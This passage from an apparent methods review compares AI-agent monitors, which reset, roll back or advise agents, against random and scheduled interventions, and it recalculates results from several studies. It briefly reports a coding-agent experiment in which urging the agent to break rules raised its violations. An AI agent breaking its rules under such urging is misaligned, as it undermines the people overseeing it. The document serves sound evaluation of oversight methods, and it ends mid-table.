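Lazaridis and colleagues compared their chosen edit with five random ones. This control has the same logic as a matched random monitor, although they edited models rather than resetting agents. Each random edit changed the same number of model units as the chosen edit, in the same layers and in the same way, but they picked the units at random. With reasoning turned off, none of E4B's 48 outputs looped after the chosen edit, compared with 15% to 21% after the random edits. For the 26B model in the same mode, four of the five random edits did at least as well as the chosen one.

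The chosen edit beat all five random ones in four of the eight combinations of model and reasoning mode. If the eight were independent, this would happen by luck about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because both modes of a model share the same chosen edit and the same five random ones. Lazaridis and colleagues say that five draws are too few for a calibrated randomisation test. The draws were still useful because they kept the team from claiming that the units chosen for the 26B model were special.

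For a monitor that resets agents, each random draw requires rerunning the whole benchmark. Nineteen draws of 720 runs would take 13,680 runs and would make only the random group's result precise. The monitored group's 1.8-point error would remain, so even with unlimited random draws, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of 5 points or more. Splitting the runs evenly between the two groups is usually better.

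### A comparison that needs no new runs

Randomisation tests work best when the draws need no new runs, as with a monitor that only stops runs. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a coding agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B. It checks seven rules at every step, one of which fires if the agent has repeated failed actions at least eight times in the last 50 steps. A running score starts at 1, grows by about 7% at each step where any rule fires, and shrinks by about 23% at each step where none does. From step 50 onwards, the monitor stops the run if the score has reached 100. If some rule fires at every step, the run ends at step 73.

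Chen and colleagues chose the rules using 180 recorded runs and tested them on 120 others, each on a different task from SWE-bench Lite. Of those 120 runs, 22 would have succeeded. The monitor stopped 32 runs, including 3 of those 22.

Picking 32 of the 120 runs at random is like drawing 32 balls from a bag with 22 white balls and 98 black ones, without putting any back. The number of successes hit follows the hypergeometric distribution:

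P(k successes hit) = C(22, k) × C(98, 32 − k)/C(120, 32)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The average is 22 × 32/120, or 5.9. The chance of hitting three or fewer is about 10%, so the monitor did better than the average random choice, but luck could explain it. If it had hit one fewer success, the figure would have been 3%. On the 180 runs used to choose the rules, the monitor hit only 1 success where random stopping would have hit about 9, which shows why the test needs separate data.

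The same calculation is more favourable to StopLoss. In the SWE-bench Pro test, which included 144 successful runs, random stopping would end as few of those runs as StopLoss did only about 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues had only 22 successful runs, so they had little chance of getting a clear answer.

A run that ends before step 50 can't trigger the monitor, but a random draw matched only on the number of stopped runs might pick it. Suppose 6 of the successes and 14 of the failures had ended by then. Choosing 32 of the remaining 100 runs at random would stop 5.1 successes on average, and three or fewer about 17% of the time. Someone with the full logs should therefore draw each random stop from the runs still going at the step where the monitor stopped one.

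The count also leaves out computation, which the monitor is meant to save. The monitor saved 34.5% of the tokens by stopping 27% of the runs. Skipping a random 27% of runs before they started would save about 27% of the tokens on average and lose nearly twice as many successes. The monitor looks better in this comparison, but much of the saving may come from the step limit, since any rule that acts only after step 50 will stop long runs, which use more tokens. A random baseline matched on steps would show how much of the saving comes from the limit.

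Replaying recorded runs also takes far fewer runs than comparing two live groups. If the monitor's true hit rates are the ones Chen and colleagues observed, about 360 recorded runs would give 80% power to show that it chooses better than chance. The resulting difference in success rates is only 2.4 points, and detecting it with two separate live groups would take about 3,400 runs in each. The replay needs fewer because the monitor and the random draw choose from the same runs, so chance variation in the agent's performance affects both equally.

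The method also works for clean restarts on a single task. The selection gain there is q(a − φ), which doesn't depend on how restarts turn out. A developer can therefore let the monitor record its alarms without acting on them, then count how many occurred in runs that later succeeded. Across many tasks, the developer has to count within each task. The method doesn't work for warnings, rollbacks or restarts that keep old files.

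### Randomising within each run

Sawarni and colleagues don't need a separate random group for each monitor, because their runs with coin-flip interventions can serve to evaluate many policies.

Their simplest estimate is the effect of one intervention when later ones remain random. A model first predicts the run's final outcome from its history so far, once with the intervention (m₁) and once without (m₀). To keep the test fair, it makes these predictions for runs that it wasn't trained on. Each decision then gets a score:

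score = m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀)

Y is the run's actual outcome, A is 1 if the coin led to an intervention and 0 if not, and e is the coin's probability of intervening, which was one half. The average score estimates the effect.

The last two terms correct the predictions. Suppose the model predicts 60% success with a review and 50% without, but the true rates are 70% and 50%. A reviewed decision then scores 0.9 if the run succeeds and −1.1 if it fails, which averages 0.3. An unreviewed decision scores −0.9 if the run succeeds and 1.1 if it fails, which averages 0.1. The overall average is 0.2, the true effect, even though the model predicted 0.1. Better predictions reduce the noise, but the estimate is right on average even when they are poor, because the experimenter knows the coin's probability.

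To estimate the value of a whole policy, Sawarni and colleagues start with each run's outcome and correct it at every decision where the coin and the policy disagreed:

value of policy = average of [Y + Σ (π − A) × b]

Here π is 1 if the policy would intervene at that point and 0 if it wouldn't, and b is the estimated benefit of intervening there and following the policy afterwards. The correction adds b when the policy would have intervened but the coin flip resulted in no intervention, and subtracts b in the opposite case.

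This relies on four assumptions. The recorded outcome must be the one those interventions produce, the choice to intervene must depend only on the recorded history, every choice the policy might make must have had some chance of happening, and one run must not affect another. Deciding whether to intervene by coin flip satisfies the second and third. Separate runs could still affect each other, for instance by competing for the same overloaded server.

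The policy estimates also need a correct model of the benefit, b. In the simulated shop, Sawarni and colleagues assumed that b was a weighted sum of 24 features, such as which tool the agent was about to use and whether an earlier call had failed, with different weights in each of four phases of the conversation. If the true benefit has another form, the confidence intervals can miss it more often than they should. For the simulated phone, the team chose the model's form after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals do not account for that choice.

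The same runs can show where an intervention matters. With an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read the shop's records had almost no effect on average, but reviewing calls for account details helped. In the coding-agent experiment, urging the agent to break the rules raised violations by 5.7 points (95% interval 2.3 to 9.2) when at least 80% of the tests passed, and by 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when fewer than half did. A separate random group would have given only an average over such cases, unless the experimenter had also recorded and analysed every random choice.

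Testing many groups separately makes false positives more likely. The phone experiment covered 49 groups of tool calls. Even if reviews had no effect in any group, two or three of 49 separate 95% intervals would exclude zero on average. *evalci* can apply a standard correction for this when comparing models. Another option is to use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to hold for all the comparisons at once.

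### What a separate random group costs by comparison

Within-run randomisation needs fewer runs per policy as the number of policies grows. Sawarni and colleagues needed 2,280 runs to estimate all nine of their review policies this way, compared with 4,104 to test them directly, excluding runs without reviews. Estimating a tenth policy would need no new runs, while testing it directly would need another 456.

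The direct tests supported the model's estimates but were a fairly coarse check. With 456 independent runs in each group, the standard error of the difference between two success rates can be as high as 3.3 percentage points, so the tests could easily have missed an error of a point or two, which is as large as many selection gains. The intervals also treat all runs as independent, although the team ran each of the 228 tasks ten times. They may be too narrow if reviews help much more on some tasks than on others.

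To get a selection gain from such data, an experimenter would record the monitor's alarms at every decision, estimate the value of following them, and subtract the value of intervening at random at the same rate. The formula can also estimate the value of the random policy if π is a probability instead of 0 or 1. No separate estimate is needed if the coin's probability equals the monitor's firing rate at each decision, because the recorded runs are then a random baseline and their average outcome is its result.

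Resets are harder to test than reviews. A fair coin flipped at every step would reset 99.9% of runs within ten steps, so the agent would hardly ever finish a task. The chance of a reset would have to be much lower, perhaps 5% at each step. But the score divides by that probability, so any error in predicting the outcome after a reset would be multiplied by 20, compared with 2 for a fair coin. An experimenter would need many more runs or a much better model for predicting outcomes.

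A separate random group needs no model of how benefits depend on the run's history, and it tests interventions at the rate the system will make them. It is probably the better choice for one finished monitor that resets agents, even though detecting a small gain takes thousands of runs. Randomising within runs makes more sense earlier, when a developer is still deciding which alarms, thresholds or kinds of step to act on, provided the intervention is light enough to make often.

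## The WhoDunitEnv study and its random monitor

In their guessing-game study, Barbi and colleagues compared a trained monitor with a random one in two games with three models. They list the result of every run, so readers can recalculate the margins and look for their causes. They want to catch "rogue" agents, meaning agents that become confused and ruin the task for their team, for example by passing on false information or guessing too soon. The term doesn't imply malice or disobedience.

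### Two versions of a guessing game

WhoDunitEnv resembles the board game Guess Who. Each suspect has a set of attributes, such as a brown hat, a sad mood or an interest in basketball, and a team of agents has to work out which suspect is the culprit. The game ends when any agent accuses someone or when the turns run out, so one agent who accuses too early can lose the game for the whole team.

In the asymmetric version, one agent, Accuser, knows exactly what the culprit looks like but knows nothing about the suspects. The other, Intel, can see all ten suspects but doesn't know who the culprit is. Accuser can ask whether a particular suspect has an attribute such as blue eyes, or ask for general information. Intel can answer yes or no, or choose an attribute and list every suspect who has it. They have 31 turns.

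In the symmetric version, every agent sees all 20 suspects and holds a few facts about the culprit. On its turn an agent can share a fact, accuse a suspect or skip. The limit is 20 turns.

The players were Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o, all models from 2024. They often struggled when the instructions mentioned suspects, culprits and accusations, possibly because of their safety training. Barbi and colleagues therefore asked them to give an award to a "winner" instead.

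### The monitor and the reset

An agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. The monitor looks at each place where the agent writes a suspect's number, and takes the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens there. It uses up to three statistics, all based on a token's surprisal, −log p, which is large when the token is unlikely:

- entropy, H = −Σ p log p, the average surprisal
- varentropy, Σ p(−log p − H)², the variance of the surprisal
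- kurtosis, Σ p(−log p − H)⁴ / varentropy², which is high when a few very unlikely tokens account for most of that variance

An agent that assigns a 50% probability to each of two suspects has an entropy of 0.69 and a varentropy of zero. If it assigns 97% to one suspect and 3% to the other, the entropy falls to 0.13 and the varentropy rises to 0.35.

The monitor feeds the highest value of each statistic in the agent's text, along with the turn number, into a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small. The model can also use powers and products of these inputs. Barbi and colleagues trained it on 210 games to predict from any turn whether the game would end in success. They tried different combinations of statistics, polynomial degrees and alarm thresholds, and kept the version that did best on 90 validation games. A monitor scored better for raising an alarm in a failed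 game and worse for raising one at any point in a successful game.

The chosen statistics varied between models. For Accuser, the best monitor used varentropy with Qwen, entropy with GPT-4o, and both varentropy and kurtosis with Llama. The turn number was always an input.

When the monitor predicts failure, the system wipes the conversation and restarts the game. Barbi and colleagues capped the resets at one or two. A restarted game evidently gets a new allowance of turns, because Qwen's asymmetric games averaged 34.3 turns with random resets, more than the limit of 31 for a single game. The second attempt should therefore be about as likely to succeed as the first was at the start.

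### The random monitor

The random monitor fires with a fixed probability, which Barbi and colleagues chose because it gave the largest gain on the validation games. They allowed the random monitor one reset, which matches the real monitor's cap but not the number of resets the real monitor used.

Qwen's asymmetric games averaged 23.9 turns without resets, 31.7 with the monitor and 34.3 with random resets. The extra turns should, if anything, have helped the random group. But turn counts don't show how many resets there were, because a few late resets can add as many turns as a larger number of early ones.

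The reset caps may also differ. In the asymmetric game, Accuser and Intel have separate monitors, so a cap of one reset per monitor allows two resets per game. Barbi and colleagues describe the random classifier as one "that can reset once", which could mean once per agent or once per game.

These mismatches matter less here than in many other experiments. If a new game has the same chance of success as the one it replaces, random resets don't improve the average success rate, however often they occur. GPT-4o's results fit this, since random resets changed its success rate by only 0.6 points in the asymmetric game and 0.2 in the symmetric one. The rate and timing of resets matter more when failing games last longer than successful ones, as they did for Qwen and Llama in the asymmetric game.

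### How far the monitor beat chance

All groups played the same 180 test games. Qwen and Llama played them four times (720 games per group) and GPT-4o three times (540 per group). The table gives percentage success rates with one reset allowed, recalculated from the individual runs. The intervals treat every game as independent.

| Game and model | No resets | Random resets | Monitor | Monitor minus random (95% interval) |
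|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, Qwen | 59.9 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 7.6 (2.8 to 12.5) |
| Asymmetric, Llama | 53.6 | 54.7 | 64.3 | 9.6 (4.5 to 14.6) |
| Asymmetric, GPT-4o | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.3 | 5.7 (0.1 to 11.4) |
| Symmetric, Qwen | 61.5 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 1.9 (−3.0 to 6.9) |
| Symmetric, Llama | 56.4 | about 60.0 | 63.5 | 3.5 (−1.5 to 8.5) |
| Symmetric, GPT-4o | 67.2 | 67.4 | 71.3 | 3.9 (−1.6 to 9.4) |

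Compared with no resets, the monitor gains an average of 7.2 points and random resets gain 1.8, so the monitor's average margin over random is 5.4 points. Barbi and colleagues report an average margin of 6.3 points over the best baseline, but the individual runs don't yield that figure.

In the asymmetric game, the margins over random intervention are probably real. The worst monitored run beat the best random run for both Qwen and GPT-4o. Llama has the largest margin but also the most erratic results. Its four monitored runs ranged from 55.6% to 73.3%, and one did worse than the best random run. Their standard deviation was 7.4 points, about twice what independent games would produce, and the cause is unclear. An interval for Llama's margin based on the variation between runs, instead of between games, would reach or nearly reach zero, depending on the method.

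None of the three symmetric margins is distinguishable from zero on its own. But all three are positive, and their average is 3.1 points, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 6.1, so the monitor probably did a little better than chance there too. Random resets produced over half of Qwen's gain in this game and about half of Llama's. These fractions are very rough, because even Qwen's total gain of 4.6 points has an interval that includes zero.

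Allowing a second reset raised the asymmetric success rate to 72.2% for Qwen and 69.0% for Llama. The largest gain in WhoDunitEnv, 17.4 points, also came with two resets, when Llama played a harder version with 14 suspects. The monitor had trained on games with ten suspects, so it carried over well. But the random monitor never got a second reset, so these results don't show how much of the extra gain came from the monitor's choices.

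The published GPT-4o figures for two resets appear to contain an error. They give a success rate of 69.2% and a precision of 64.6%, where precision is the share of accusations that were correct. Precision can't be lower than the success rate, because every success requires a correct accusation. If the two columns were swapped, the second reset lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 68.3% to 64.6%, and the average gain from two resets across the three models was about 10 points, not the 11.8 that Barbi and colleagues report.

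### Games that ran out of turns

A team can fail by accusing the wrong suspect or by never accusing anyone. Dividing the success rate by the precision gives the share of games that ended in an accusation, which separates the two kinds of failure. The table shows this share for the asymmetric game with one reset allowed.

| Model | Outcome | No resets | Random resets | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
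| Qwen | Games with no accusation | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| Qwen | Accusations that were correct | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Llama | Games with no accusation | 28% | 25% | 15% |
| Llama | Accusations that were correct | 75% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | Games with no accusation | under 1% | 0% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | Accusations that were correct | 62% | 63% | 69% |

Llama's monitor hardly improved the accuracy of accusations. About 9.7 points of its 10.7-point gain came from more games reaching an accusation, as did about 7 points of Qwen's 10.3-point gain. Random resets also left fewer games unfinished for both models, but did not make the accusations more accurate.

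Part of the real monitor's advantage over the random one may come from timing alone, rather than from detecting the agent's uncertainty. The real monitor's inputs include the turn number, and a game that has already run long is more likely to fail. Barbi and colleagues found that alarms in games that would have succeeded usually came early, while later alarms were often followed by failure. A random monitor that intervenes with a fixed probability can't target the later turns.

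The study lacks a control that restarts games based only on a time limit. This control would let every game run to its limit, then replay any game in which nobody made an accusation. If the replays succeeded as often as ordinary games, Qwen's success rate would rise to about 74% and Llama's to about 69%, compared with 70.1% and 64.3% with the monitor. Qwen would also use fewer turns per game, about 29 instead of 31.7.

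The games that run out of turns may be harder than average, which would make the replays less successful. But even if a replay succeeded only three-quarters as often as an ordinary game, the timer would roughly match the monitor for both models. This rough calculation can't replace running the experiment, but it makes the Qwen and Llama margins much weaker evidence that the monitor detects confusion.

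The GPT-4o results are better evidence, although the margin is smaller. The GPT-4o agents almost always made an accusation, so a timer that replays unfinished games would have changed almost nothing. The monitor raised the share of correct accusations from 62% to 69%, while random resets left it almost unchanged, so the monitor had to be choosing games in which the agents were heading for a wrong answer. If a new game has the same 62% chance of success as the old one, a perfect monitor with a single decision would add 23.6 points. This monitor achieved about a quarter of that gain.

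### Worse monitors and a smaller reset

Barbi and colleagues also tried replacing parts of the system for Qwen in the asymmetric game. The monitor that ranked second on the validation games reached 69.3%, almost as good as the winner's 70.1%. The one that ranked last reached 62.0%, close to the 62.5% from random resets.

The worst monitor is a useful second control. Games with it averaged 30.6 turns, close to the 31.7 with the best monitor, so the 8-point difference between the two monitors is hard to attribute to extra turns. But Barbi and colleagues picked it because it did badly, so it isn't a neutral control, and its choices could be worse than chance. The comparison also doesn't rule out the timing explanation, since a monitor can do badly by intervening at the wrong stage of the game.

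Another test kept the best monitor, but an alarm only made the agent that triggered it redo its step, leaving the conversation unchanged. Success was 56.6%, about 13 points below the full reset. It was also below the published average of 59.8% for no resets, but that difference is within the noise. One possible reason for the poor result is that a false statement already in the conversation still misleads an agent that tries again. The games also got shorter, averaging 20.1 turns, which suggests that the agents made accusations sooner.

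### What set off the alarms

To see what the monitors were detecting, Barbi and colleagues read 50 asymmetric games in which an alarm had gone off for Llama. In 24, an agent had shared incorrect information. In eight, an agent kept asking about the same suspect after it had received the answer. In four, an agent lost track of its role, and in two, Accuser forgot something important that Intel had told it. The researchers found nothing clearly wrong in the other 12.

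They concluded that the gains come from accurate monitoring. The review shows that most alarms occurred in games with a visible problem, but it has no comparison group. If agents share false information in nearly half of all games, a random alarm would often land in such a game too. In a stronger test, reviewers would judge the alarms mixed with randomly chosen turns from the same stages of other games, without knowing which were which.

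Barbi and colleagues suspect that many early alarms in successful games followed errors that the agents later corrected. In those cases, a reset would put a likely success at risk. The monitors also raised no alarm in roughly half of the failed games, or about 20% of all games.

### Fishing and code generation

GovSim is a game in which agents share a stock of fish. In each round, they decide how many to catch and then discuss their plans. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the original stock. The group survives if the stock stays above a minimum for 12 rounds. The system can't undo a catch, so a reset only returns the agents to their last discussion, which they repeat without knowing about the first one. The study allowed at most one reset.

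Barbi and colleagues had to use different models here because Llama-3-70B and Qwen-1.5-72B almost never survived, which left no successful games for training a monitor. With the larger Qwen-1.5-110B, the survival rate rose from 35% without the monitor to 55% with it, which is a rise from seven to 11 survivals in only 20 test games. If the monitor had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about a third of the time. GPT-4o survived every game with or without the monitor. Its efficiency, a measure of how well the agents used the fish, rose from 69.1% to 76.0%, but this difference could also be due to chance.

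The GovSim results compare the monitor only with no intervention. Even if the gains are real, they could come from the second discussion, which gives the agents another chance to agree on a sensible catch. Repeating the discussion at random would test this, but 20 games would be far too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

The July 2025 workshop version by Barbi and colleagues adds code generation, where the largest gain was 2.5%. Random resets improved Qwen's results by about as much in both versions of the guessing game, so a gain of that size over no intervention would be weak evidence that a monitor's choice of when to intervene had helped.

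## What other comparisons with random or scheduled interventions have found

Random resets did no harm in the guessing game, because a new game was about as likely to succeed as the one it replaced. Some other interventions do a lot of damage when applied at random, and others help a great deal. In either case, a comparison with the unassisted agent is a poor test of the monitor.

### Rollbacks that lowered success however they were timed

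Vasudev and colleagues found that rollbacks triggered by a critic lowered Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA from 57.0% to 51.0%, little better than the 49.0% with random rollbacks at the same rate. The critic was still good at predicting failure, with an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. It is a small model (0.6 billion parameters) trained on 7,636 steps from agent runs, each labelled by how the run ended. Critics with 14 billion parameters were no better at predicting failure.

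Two other policies did slightly better. With a stricter alarm threshold (0.7 instead of 0.6), the critic reached 54.0%. A rule that allowed no interventions until after step 5 reached 53.0%. It avoided the first two steps, where rollbacks did nearly all their damage.

The 54.0% success rate is the best result from six thresholds tried on the same 100 questions, and no random group intervened at that threshold's rate to provide a fair control. A stricter threshold should trigger fewer rollbacks, and random rollbacks also did less harm when they were rarer, so fewer rollbacks alone might explain the result. The results are also noisy. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 should have reduced the harm, but success fell from 51% to 43%.

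Vasudev and colleagues don't state how many runs produced each of these figures. The random groups that intervened on 20% and 50% of steps scored 48.3% and 41.7%, which are probably averages of three runs, since a single run of 100 questions can't produce a fractional percentage. The critic's scores at the six thresholds are all whole percentages and may come from single runs. In the main experiment, apparently the same critic at the same threshold averaged 54.7% over three runs, none of which fell below 54%. Using that average, the critic's lead over matched random rollbacks is 5.7 points instead of 2. The team estimates that three runs of 100 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, so the critic may have chosen somewhat better than chance, though it still made the agent worse.

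The largest losses have no random control. MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points with calibrated rollbacks, but it received 2.7 interventions per task, compared with 0.7 for GLM-4.7, which lost less than 2 points. Random rollbacks at MiniMax's rate would show whether the critic's timing caused the loss or whether interruptions at any moment hurt this agent's performance.

### What perfect prediction could add

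To explain these losses, Vasudev and colleagues compare each task's outcome with and without the critic. The recovery rate, r, is the share of the agent's failures that become successes with the critic. The disruption rate, d, is the share of its successes that become failures. If the agent fails a share p of tasks on its own, then

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In one run, Qwen-3-8B solved 58 of 100 questions alone. With rollbacks, it solved 7 of the 42 it had failed (r = 17%) and failed 11 of the 58 it had solved (d = 19%), a net change of −4 points. At those rates, the critic would help only an agent that fails more than d/(r + d) = 53% of its tasks.

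The totals published for HotPotQA and GAIA (a set of tasks for general assistants) don't fit this account. For GLM-4.7, they include 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear gain, but the model never improved on either benchmark.

Both rates also include changes that would happen without a critic. Picking the better of two complete runs with hindsight would raise Qwen-3-8B's success from 57% to 68%. If both runs were unassisted, the second solved about 11 questions that the first failed, and it should fail about as many that the first solved. The 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions would therefore be close to what two unassisted runs produce. This variation cancels out of the overall change, but it makes the critic appear to cause more recoveries and disruptions than it does.

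The team used the same data to estimate how much a perfect critic could add by rolling back only the runs that were going to fail. The table compares this with perfect selection between two complete runs.

| Agent on HotPotQA | Success alone | Rollbacks with perfect prediction | Best of two with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
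| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Always choosing the better of two runs gives the same result as restarting every failed run from scratch. For all three agents, a new attempt therefore rescues more failures than a rollback, even when only the runs that need a rollback get one, so better prediction can't close the gap.

Selecting between runs is difficult because it requires recognising the correct answer. When two runs disagreed, selecting by the critic's scores gave the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. These are too few cases to judge how well this method works.

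Interventions did better on ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B solves very few tasks. A pilot with 50 tasks gave a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%, so the critic should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and it failed 89% of the time. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best of four variants, a warning, raised success from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014). Correcting for the four variants would give a p-value of about 0.056. The test had no random group, so warnings at random moments might have helped as much. Waiting until after step 5 protects quick correct answers, which this agent rarely has, and it did badly here, with 4.3% success for rollbacks and 5.8% for warnings.

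### Help at difficult moments

Random interventions look much better when they bring in a more capable model. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that fetch and move objects in a simulated house, sometimes on ambiguous instructions. At any step, a helper could choose the action for the agent. The helper was either a stronger model or a search procedure that compared up to five possible actions.

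One policy requested help whenever a scoring model's estimate of the chance of success from the current state fell below a threshold. The control requested help at random. The table shows success rates for the lower of two help settings, where both policies used similar amounts of help. The average number of helped steps per task is in brackets.

| Agent, tasks and helper | No help | Random states | Difficult states |
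|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, harder tasks, GPT-4o | 23% | 48% (1.2) | 30% (0.9) |
| Llama 3B, harder tasks, stronger Llama | 30% | 48% (1.1) | 43% (1.0) |
| GPT-4o-mini, harder tasks, search | 23% | 25% (1.0) | 23% (1.2) |
| Llama 3B, harder tasks, search | 30% | 43% (1.4) | 40% (1.1) |
| Llama 3B, easier tasks, stronger Llama | 35% | 38% (0.6) | 33% (0.6) |

Random help scored higher in every row, but each test set had only 40 tasks, so one task changes a score by 2.5 points. Even the 18-point gap in the top row could be due to chance, and the rows are not independent because they share tasks and scoring models. With more help, the results were mixed. For GPT-4o-mini with search, asking for help at difficult states reached 50% with 2.5 helped steps, while asking at random states reached 33% with 3.9.

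Min and colleagues attribute the poor results to toggling, in which the agent and the helper keep alternating without finishing the task. The helper takes one good action, which raises the estimated chance of success above the threshold, so the agent takes over again. The agent soon gets back into difficulty, and the helper returns for one more step. The scoring model estimates how bad the current state is, but not what the agent will do after the help ends. In their example run, random help led to success at step 10, while the threshold policy was stuck in this loop. A single run can't show how much toggling contributed to the averages.

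The scoring model also seemed better than random selection at choosing whole tasks to hand over, but the two methods used different amounts of help. With a helper that always succeeds, choosing tasks by difficulty gave GPT-4o-mini 75% success, compared with 38% when a random 30% of tasks were handed over. To raise success from 23% without help to 75%, the helper must have taken over at least 52% of the tasks. The 38% also looks like an error, because perfect help on 30% of tasks should give about 46%, and the published figure is identical to the result with GPT-4o as the helper.

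Their own policy takes later steps into account. They first collected runs in which help came at random, at seven rates from never to always, and recorded which state followed each action. They then set a price, r, for each use of help and worked out the best choice in every recorded state. The policy asks for help when

extra chance of success > r × extra expected uses of help

The right-hand side includes help that the agent will need later, so a step of help that leads straight to another carries a large penalty. Raising r makes the policy ask less often. Finally, they trained a model to imitate these choices in new states.

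With about one helped step per task, this policy solved 62.5% of the harder tasks for Llama 3B, compared with 47.5% for random help and 67.5% for help at every step. On the easier tasks, it solved 60% and random help solved 50%, both with about 1.5 helped steps per task. Across the two sets, the policy solved 10 more of the 80 tasks than random help did, a lead of 12.5 points with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 28. When the search procedure provided the help, the lead was only about 2 points.

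These results suggest that a policy trained on the effects of help can beat random help, though the test was small. On the harder tasks, the same amount of help given at random states produced about half of the policy's 32.5-point gain over the unassisted agent.

### What a fixed schedule controls for

A fixed schedule intervenes at the same step, or at the same interval, in every run. Comparing a monitor with a schedule tuned on separate tasks shows whether the monitor does more than act at a sensible stage of the run, which a comparison with random timing often can't show. The timer in the robot experiment served this purpose. A schedule's timing also doesn't depend on a random draw, but it can happen to coincide with a particular stage of the work, such as when agents usually start testing a fix.

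A restart schedule that suits one model may not suit another. Jain and Vedam recorded five attempts by each of two models at each of seven issues from SymPy, a mathematics library, with a limit of 30 model calls per attempt. From the recordings, they calculated the effect of restarting every run still going after 16 calls and giving it the remaining 14. For GPT-5.6 Luna, calculated success rose from 82.9% to 85.1%, a gain of 2.29 points (95% interval 0.00 to 6.86). For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it fell from 68.6% to 26.3%, a loss of 42.29 points (17.71 to 69.14). Luna usually solved an issue within 12 calls, but DeepSeek often needed more than 20, so 14 calls were rarely enough for DeepSeek.

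Luna's whole gain came from one run. By call 16, every attempt had succeeded on five of the seven issues, and restarts never worked on a sixth issue. On the remaining issue, one attempt in five was still going and would have failed, and four of the five recorded attempts had succeeded within 14 calls. The average gain over the seven issues is therefore 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 points.

The gain did not recur on 12 new issues. Luna solved seven of them by call 15 in every attempt, so the cutoff never took effect on those. On the other five, it succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, at call 23, and the cutoff would have prevented that success. Over all 19 issues, the cutoff changed the success rate by −0.21 points (−4.21 to 2.53).

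Jain and Vedam also calculated how much a perfect alarm would have added at call 16. For Luna on the original seven issues, it would have added 2.29 points, the same as the timer. For DeepSeek, it would have added nothing, because no restart would have rescued a failing run. Either a perfect alarm or no intervention would have avoided the timer's 42-point loss.

They then checked whether the data could support a choice between restarting and continuing on each task. Their audit puts a confidence interval around each option's success rate and recommends one only if the intervals don't overlap. The intervals are wide because they have to hold for 156 comparisons at once. None of the 103 comparisons with a live run passed, but none could have with five attempts per task. Even if one option succeeded in all five attempts and the other in none, the intervals would overlap, because the first would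 have a lower limit of about 15% and the second an upper limit of about 85%. Passing with such an extreme result would take at least 14 attempts per option. The sample was therefore too small to support a choice, and the audit provides no evidence that restarting and continuing are equally good.

Another of their experiments tested scheduled restarts on four hard issues with a budget of 60 calls. Restarting after 30 calls solved 9%, while a single long attempt solved 5%. Many of the long attempts had crashed after three invalid responses in a row, and a policy that restarted only after a crash also solved 9%. Any comparison of restarts should let the unmonitored agent use the rest of its budget after a crash. Otherwise, both timers and monitors will get credit for gains that come from restarting crashed runs.

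### A controller that intervenes on a fifth of turns

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared a trained controller with a schedule that intervened about as often. Their system, SURE-Act, works in the simulated phone environment ToolSandbox. It forces the agent's next turn to be one of four kinds of action: asking the user a question, looking something up, making a change that can be undone, or making one that can't. For training data, they copied the environment at 1,036 points, tried each permitted kind of action, and let the agent finish the task each time.

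When the controller stayed in charge throughout, it overrode 93% of turns, and the agent's score fell by 7.1 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then added a rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller chooses the same kind of action three times in a row. This cut overrides to 23% of turns, and the agent scored 3.4 points higher than it did unassisted.

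The schedule overrode 23% of turns too, but always forced the same kind of action. In a direct comparison, the controller gained 2.8 points over the unassisted agent and the schedule gained 0.8. The difference was 2.0 points (95% interval −0.4 to 4.4), and a repeat of the experiment gave 1.4 points (−1.4 to 4.2). The controller may be slightly better, but both intervals include zero, so the two could be equally good. The intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about new kinds of task, because every test reused the same 82 families of related tasks.

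SURE-Act beat rules adapted from two other published systems by 15.1 and 14.4 points, but those rules intervened on every turn. Across nine decision rules, those that intervened more often tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.77). A system can therefore look far better than rivals that intervene more often, even if it is no better at choosing when to intervene.

Random choice would also have been a weak control. Liu and colleagues used the recorded outcomes to score each choice by task success minus penalties for cost and serious errors. Choosing at random among the permitted kinds of action scored 7.2 points below the controller, partly because it often led to needless questions or irreversible changes. Always looking something up scored only 1.7 points below the controller.

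On 89 new task families, the controller did no better in the recorded data than always using the best single kind of action, and it identified the best action no better than chance. With the handover rule, it still raised the average score on these families by 2.2 points for the Qwen3-8B agent and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, but both intervals include zero when the analysis treats each task family as a unit. If the gains are real, they probably come more from a few early interventions followed by a handover than from the choice of action.

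### A monitor against a periodic adviser

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that monitors coding agents using fixed rules. The rules detect loops, skipped stages such as testing, and long stretches without moving to the next stage. When a rule fires, a stronger model usually writes advice for the agent's next step. For the more serious problems, the system also blocks the action the agent was about to take.

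One control had no monitor and called the same adviser every five steps. Another kept the monitor but replaced the adviser with standard messages. The table shows the percentage of issues solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent | Alone | Monitor with standard messages | Adviser every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
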